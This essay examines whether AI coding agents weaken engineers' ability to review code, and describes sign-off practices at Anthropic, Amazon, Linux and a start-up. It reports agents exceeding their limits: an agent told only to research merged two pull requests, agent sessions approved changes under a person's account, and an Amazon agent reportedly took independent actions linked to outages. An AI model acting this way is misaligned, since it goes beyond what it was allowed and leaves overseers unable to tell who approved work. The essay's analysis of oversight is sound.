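None of this shows that experts lose what they know. The best-known evidence that they do comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The study included only procedures that the doctors performed without the software.

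*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 such procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, and the season or some other change at the centres may have played a part. The doctors also may not have lost any ability, since three months is a short time in which to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the software pointing things out. The result is the same for the patient, but a habit of careful searching might be easier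 to restore than a lost ability.

The software may do beginners less harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with such software later performed better than those who trained conventionally. They studied only six doctors, using existing records, so the finding is tentative. Still, it suggests that a tool that weakens experts may not stop beginners from learning. Software that marks a growth shows a beginner where to look, but an agent may fix a bug without the engineer seeing how it arose.

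Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. In the hardest condition, the pilots flew by hand from basic instruments. The researchers counted how often the pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

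*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes pilots who could still control the aircraft reasonably well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is worrying for anyone who supervises machines, because supervisors need to understand what is happening far more often than they need manual skill.

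The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them in the same way at the start of their careers. Flying without a map is also harder than flying with one, so the pilots might have made some of the errors however much they practised. Sixteen pilots is a small group, and a simulator lacks the pressure of a real emergency. The contrast between manual and mental skills is the more useful finding, because it shows that skills can fade at different rates in the same person.

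### Developers' own accounts

The evidence of skill loss among software engineers is mostly self-reported. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) collected such reports before agents were in wide use. Many developers said AI helped them expand their knowledge faster. In the survey, 94 respondents were concerned about relying on it too much, 88 about gaps in their knowledge and 87 about poor problem-solving skills. One developer said people "just throw the error, or whatever problem" at ChatGPT and let it produce the fix. Others said correcting the AI's suggestions exercised a different, more creative kind of problem-solving.

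Such reports are good evidence of what developers now do, but weaker evidence of what they can still do. People who use AI may feel less capable because they notice how quickly it works, or more capable because its successes feel like their own. But participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had some sense of how AI affected their learning. Those with AI said they had learned less, and some who left comments wished they had paid more attention or admitted to feeling "lazy".

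The engineers at Anthropic who were unworried about their own skills claimed that lost skills would come back if they ever needed them. This is plausible for engineers who once had those skills, since people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. But relearning still takes time, and an engineer has very little of it when a payment system is down. Bainbridge saw the same problem with plant operators. The claim also doesn't apply to newcomers, who have no earlier skill to recover.

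Their other claim, that the old skills no longer matter, is surely true of remembering much of a language's syntax. It is less convincing for debugging, because when an agent can't find out why its code failed, somebody else still has to. These engineers had also mostly learned to program before agents could do it for them, so their confidence is evidence about people with that background but only weak evidence about people who started later.

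### From writing code to reviewing it

People who worry about reviewers usually argue that engineers get worse at writing and debugging code when agents do it for them, because they practise less. They conclude that engineers therefore get worse at reviewing code too. That last step needs its own argument, because writing and reviewing are different jobs, and many people can judge work that they couldn't do themselves.

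Shen and Tamkin's result partly avoids the problem, because their quiz measured debugging and reading directly, but it is still inconclusive for reviewers. The gap was smallest for reading code, which takes up much of a reviewer's time. People answering a debugging question also know that something may be wrong, whereas a reviewer looks at a long series of changes that are mostly fine. The payments expert who approved the retry loop would probably have passed a debugging test on it.

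Reviewing might also maintain the skill it requires, because an engineer who reads agents' code all day is practising reading code. The study of review comments at Microsoft found that people gave more useful comments on files they had reviewed before. An engineer could therefore learn how a system works without writing much of it. This is the best reason to doubt that engineers who write less code must become worse reviewers.

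However, reviewers often get little feedback on their mistakes. An engineer who tries to fix a bug learns within minutes whether she has understood it, because the program either works or still fails. If she approves a faulty change, she may find out weeks later or never. When the fault surfaces, an agent may fix it before she hears about it. She can therefore approve hundreds of changes without discovering which kinds of fault she misses. Teams could tell reviewers about every fault that got past them, but few teams track such faults.

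Debugging also teaches engineers how systems of a given type fail, which they can't learn from reading a correct program. The engineer who traced the double charge learned that a payment can go through even when no confirmation arrives. She might not have remembered this if she had only read it in the payment company's documentation. If agents take over most debugging, newcomers will lose their main source of such knowledge, while experienced engineers will keep what they have as long as they keep using it. Knowledge of the field is less at risk, because engineers learn about tax and refunds largely from colleagues and customers.

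The inference is therefore stronger for newcomers than for experts, and stronger for knowledge of failures than for the ability to read code. Even there, it combines results from different settings. The patent lawyers worked with AI for three months, but their later task did not involve finding faults in software. The Codeforces users solved short problems with known answers. The Polish doctors searched for something easy to miss, but in medicine. None of these studies tested how well engineers find faults after months of working with agents.

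A study that did so would have to give engineers realistic changes, some with known faults, without telling them which ones. It would repeat the test six months later with new faults, and compare engineers who had left most of their debugging to agents with those who had done it themselves. It would need separate results for experienced engineers and newcomers, because newcomers have yet to acquire the skill that experienced engineers might lose. It would also have to choose at random which engineers did their own debugging, because otherwise the keenest might volunteer. Random assignment may be the hardest condition to meet, since a company would have to ask some of its engineers to work more slowly for half a year.

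## Sign-off rules, records and practice inside organisations

Companies that use agents have had to decide who approves what without such a study. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the rules at Anthropic's Claude Code team as of October. The team's agent writes about 90% of the code for its product. Osmani co-wrote the post, so it isn't independent support for his other writing on review.

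### One change to Claude Code

Suppose an engineer on the team asks Claude to change how the program caches data, or stores results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent that hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning reads the diff.

Once the pull request is open, several agents search it for bugs and others vote on each finding. The author sees only the findings that get enough votes. A separate automated review checks for security faults. The change can't merge while a required test is failing or a finding is open. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, a finding can be closed with a stated reason instead of a fix.

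A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, then reads the change and rates its risk.

| Risk | Typical changes | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and automatic updates | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

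A second classifier can trigger human review even when the rating doesn't require it, and changes to some parts of the code always need human review. The caching change needs one approval. The tests then run again on the latest version of the shared code, because two changes that pass separately can fail together. New behaviour usually reaches Anthropic's employees first, behind a flag, which is a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. Customers get it later, in stages.

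If the cache starts losing data, the engineer who merged the change will usually have to fix it, a norm the team calls "You land it, you own it". In incident reviews, the team looks for the layer of checking that should have caught the fault, not for a culprit. The norm addresses the lack of ownership that Ottenheimer saw at sketch.dev. It takes almost no effort to adopt, though the team gives no evidence that the norm itself makes anyone more careful.

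An owner also has to understand the change well enough to explain it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) identifies as most contentious the Claude Code team's claim that nobody on it has or needs a complete mental model of the program. Engineers who want to understand a part of the code ask Claude, which explains it in a few minutes. Few people could hold a whole large program in their heads before agents either, so the claim is less radical than it sounds. It is more important that somebody knows each risky part well enough to notice when Claude's explanation is wrong or omits an unwritten constraint.

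### As little human review as is safe

The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. It counts time spent fixing bad code as well as time spent reviewing, so moving work from one to the other doesn't count as a saving. The team at least chooses where to go without human review, whereas at the company that doubled its pull requests, human review decreased as the load grew.

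From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If volume doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more reverts. The revert count also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, and probably those that the team dealt with by turning off a flag. Claude may also have improved over the same months, so it is hard to credit the review process with the whole decline in the share.

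The team is also reporting on its own product, and Anthropic sells a version of the review tool. The team admits that no automatic mechanism yet requires more approvals when reverts or incidents rise. @IT reports that the engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person involved. Until then, the limit depends on people watching the figures and acting on them.

Automated review requires money rather than engineers' attention. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* put the average price at $15 to $25 per review, so a team making 20 changes a week would pay $300 to $500 a week. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reported in March that a review took about 20 minutes and that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though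 that figure excludes wrong findings that engineers accepted.

Agents can also prolong each other's work. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction overnight. The team found that about 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first review, and that the reviewer was finding a few more old bugs each time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that took five rounds or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and the author is asked to rethink, so part of that drop may follow directly from the new limit.

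The team tests its AI reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted. Engineers who know the code have confirmed each bug and its location. This directly measures what a reviewer catches, but it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't test the human approvers.

paddo, a software blogger, objects that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude. In his own work he has a model from another company review the same code, and he found 51 such reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them the second model reported a serious bug that held up when Claude checked it. One was a refund counted twice after a timeout at the payment company Stripe, a close relative of the shop's double charge.

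These counts are rough, as paddo says. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews. He also doesn't report how many bugs another review by Claude would have found. Still, adding a second model to a process that relies on one is cheap. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, so somebody or something has to check them.

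Anthropic asks its customers for stricter sign-off than its own Claude Code team uses. In March it said approval was "still a human call", and its review tool still gives customers findings rather than approvals. Its customer guide, *AI in the PR review loop*, tells them to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for the part of the codebase being changed. A customer without staged releases and quick reverts has good reason to follow the guide rather than the Claude Code team's example.

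### Senior sign-off at Amazon

After the outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026, the Financial Times obtained an internal email and a briefing note about them. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the note listed the use of generative AI without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor.

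Amazon denies much of this and says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It attributes the one AI-related incident to inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Outsiders can't tell from these conflicting accounts whether the rule ever took effect.

The reported rule is still worth considering because other companies may well try it. It addresses the danger that inexperienced engineers accept work they can't judge. But it would have stopped the wiki error only if the engineer's action had come up for approval and the senior engineer had known that the wiki was out of date. Seniority doesn't guarantee such knowledge, as the experiment with 30 developers and seven vulnerabilities suggests. A rule based on knowledge of the affected system would address the problem better.

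The rule also depends on the tool someone used, which is a poor guide to risk once most changes involve AI. A help page reworded with AI would need a senior engineer's approval, while a hand-written change to the payment code might not. The main drawback is the time the rule takes from senior engineers. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* criticises Amazon for wanting more oversight from fewer people. No published figures show whether the rule, if it existed, prevented any outages.

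Amazon does confirm a different change, saying that it added mandatory peer review for access to production, the live system, after the December outage involving its agent Kiro. The engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, although such changes normally required one, according to Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*, which also relays the Financial Times. The new review covers actions that never go through a pull request. It is likely to delay emergency repairs, because an engineer has to find a colleague first.

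Sign-off also suffers when a company rewards volume. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo telling engineers that long-term outcomes are the best way to judge them. The memo calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes deeply flawed and warns that using them as targets could do harm. But it also says they correlate well with the results Amazon wants, so managers have a reason to keep looking at them. Long-term outcomes are harder to use because a fault may surface long after the appraisal of the person who approved the work.

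### The signature on a Linux patch

Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, relies on contributors whom no single company employs or supervises. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch (a proposed change) to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a declaration that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally make the declaration. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and its version.

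This rule makes sure that an identifiable person is responsible for each contribution. GitHub similarly advises its users that they are responsible for code once they commit it. The Linux policy goes further by recording the tool's help separately from the person's declaration, so a maintainer can see that an agent took part without mistaking it for the person responsible for the patch.

The policy also tries to protect maintainers' time. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix and test the fix. It must also state anything it couldn't do and leave it to a person to send the results. The document explains that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. These steps move work from the maintainer to the contributor, who chose to use the tool.

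The rule is hard to enforce because someone can leave out the "Assisted-by" line or sign a patch without reading it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy grew out of a maintainers' meeting in 2025, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write it down but not to enforce it. No one has yet measured whether it has reduced bad patches. The policy does help a maintainer who catches someone submitting unread code, because the maintainer can refuse the patch and point to a published duty.

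### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

When an agent uses a person's account, its signature can't be told apart from the person's. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London start-up whose software analyses companies' finances for lenders. Manji is its technical lead. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a business protects its customers' data, and wanted its records to show that someone other than the author had approved each change.

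From 3 to 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main codebase, not counting routine updates by a bot. Every change had an approval from a second account and had passed the required check. But for 71 of them, or 27%, an agent session had submitted the only valid approval, using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, a marker on the change showed that an agent had also helped write the code, yet the approval record looked like one person checking another's work.

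In those 71 cases, Manji sometimes made the decision himself and had an agent pass it on, and at other times left it to agents he had told to look for faults. He didn't record who made each decision, so neither he nor an auditor can now tell.

Suppose one of the 71 changes made the software understate a borrower's debts. If Manji had read the change, his colleagues would want to know what he checked and why the code looked right. If an agent had decided to approve it, they would need the agent's instructions and trace, and would ask Manji why he had delegated that decision. He is answerable in both cases because he set up the arrangement, but the approval alone doesn't show which explanation to ask him for.

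An agent's approval may also be a weaker safeguard than a person's, because agents can share blind spots. If a company doesn't separate the two kinds of approval in its records, it can't work out how many faults its people catch, or whether a tired engineer missed a faulty change or no engineer reviewed it.

Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and letting only people give the approvals that count. The person should record each decision through a channel the agent can't use, since an agent's note that the lead had agreed would only be the agent's word. The Claude Code team has a similar rule that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. For Bashi, this would have added about seven approvals each working day, taking Manji nearly an hour and a half at twelve minutes each.

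Telling agents in writing what they may do is easier, but it didn't work reliably. In August, Manji's team started an agent with instructions to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Manji later wrote 45 standing corrections for his agents, and 35 of them existed only as text that nothing enforced.

Separate identities still wouldn't show how closely a person had looked at a change. Bashi's two other engineers approved the remaining 192 changes. One of them told Manji that agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. This engineer checked the agents' findings, usually read "a good part of the diff", and decided whether to approve. Manji therefore suggests that a team state what a person's approval means. At Bashi, it may mean that the engineer has checked the agents' findings and accepts the change, which is less than a customer might assume.

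Even when a reviewer decides carefully, the record can omit the conditions of the approval. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone correct a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the correction. Reviewers should withhold approval until someone has met their conditions.

Bashi is a tiny company, and Manji was studying his own conduct, so the 27% figure is weak evidence about other firms. But any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same gap. Both engineers said their reviews had mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them ran a test five times, and it failed three times, although the automated check had passed.

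### Keeping reviewers in practice

A reliable record of who decided doesn't help much if that person can no longer judge the work. The most obvious remedy is to do some of the work without AI. Some of Anthropic's engineers said in the 2025 interviews that they occasionally did a task by hand to maintain their skills. For experienced engineers this is only advice, because none of the experiments on skill tested how many hours of unaided work keep a reviewer competent.

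Aviation has better evidence that recent practice matters. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The researchers couldn't assign pilots to routes at random, but the result is evidence against relying on years of experience to keep an engineer's skills fresh.

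Airlines regularly send pilots back to the simulator to rehearse emergencies. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 pilots on such emergencies. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as it had in training, but less appropriately and much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. Practice had taught them what to do, but not always how to recognise when to do it. The payments expert at the online shop had the same trouble with the retry loop. An engineer may therefore gain more from working on a real bug from the queue each week, without knowing its cause, than from an exercise already labelled "lost confirmations". The drawback is that she may spend a morning on something an agent would fix in minutes.

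To prepare screeners for surprises, airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, then tell screeners whether they found them. In a laboratory version of baggage search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The study tested retraining sessions rather than targets hidden in the normal flow of bags, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to code review.

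Planted faults would also let a team estimate its catch rate, which most companies don't record. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 70%. With so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%, so the team would have to keep planting faults for months to narrow the range. The planted faults must resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove every one before release. Reviewers should also know that the practice exists. In 2021 Linux maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately faulty patches without their consent.

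Explaining an accepted change aloud takes only a few minutes. Without looking at the agent's summary, the engineer tells a colleague what the code does and what would happen if part of it failed. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how they worked. A review of 64 research reports by Kiran Bisra and colleagues (2018) found that learners who were prompted to explain material to themselves learned about half a standard deviation more. This research measured self-knowledge and learning, so using the method to find faults in agents' code is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. It would have led the shop's expert to ask about the missing confirmation.

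Some evidence for pairing juniors with seniors comes from software. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied engineers at a large American company with two office buildings. Engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more comments on their code than those with a teammate elsewhere. But they wrote less code themselves, and the senior engineers lost the most output. The study measured feedback, not the ability to review an agent's work. It suggests that teaching takes senior engineers' time, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to cut back on it. One form of pairing that takes little time is to have the junior write down a verdict on a change before seeing the senior's, though this too is advice that no trial has tested.

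### Junior hiring and the supply of reviewers

Pairing only works if a company still hires juniors. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older developers didn't fall in the same way. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI, compared with companies that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

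Neither study proves that AI caused the decline. Interest rates rose over the same period, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The supply of reviewers depends more on how long the decline lasts than on its cause.

Suppose a company has 30 engineers able to review its riskiest changes and loses three of them a year. A junior needs five years to reach that level, and half of the recruits stay and reach it. The company must then hire six juniors a year to keep 30 reviewers. If it cuts this to two, it will still have 30 for the first five years, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. After that it gains one reviewer a year and loses three, so after ten years it has 20. If it then went back to hiring six a year, it would fall to ten reviewers before the new recruits were ready. These numbers are invented, but any company that trains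 its own reviewers faces a similar delay.

A company could instead hire experienced reviewers from its competitors, but this would fail if they all stopped training people. A better objection is that agents may improve so much that ten reviewers are enough. The Claude Code team already merges low-risk changes without human approval, and that category could grow. AI might also help juniors learn faster, as it seems to have done for some of the junior patent lawyers.

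A company that keeps hiring juniors may end up paying for more reviewers than it needs, though they can do other work. If it hires too few, it can't correct the mistake for years, so some junior hiring is worth the cost even to a manager who expects agents to keep improving. But hiring isn't enough if the recruits leave every bug to agents. Someone senior has to set aside time to teach them, and under a rule like the one reported at Amazon, that person would also be spending the day approving other people's work.
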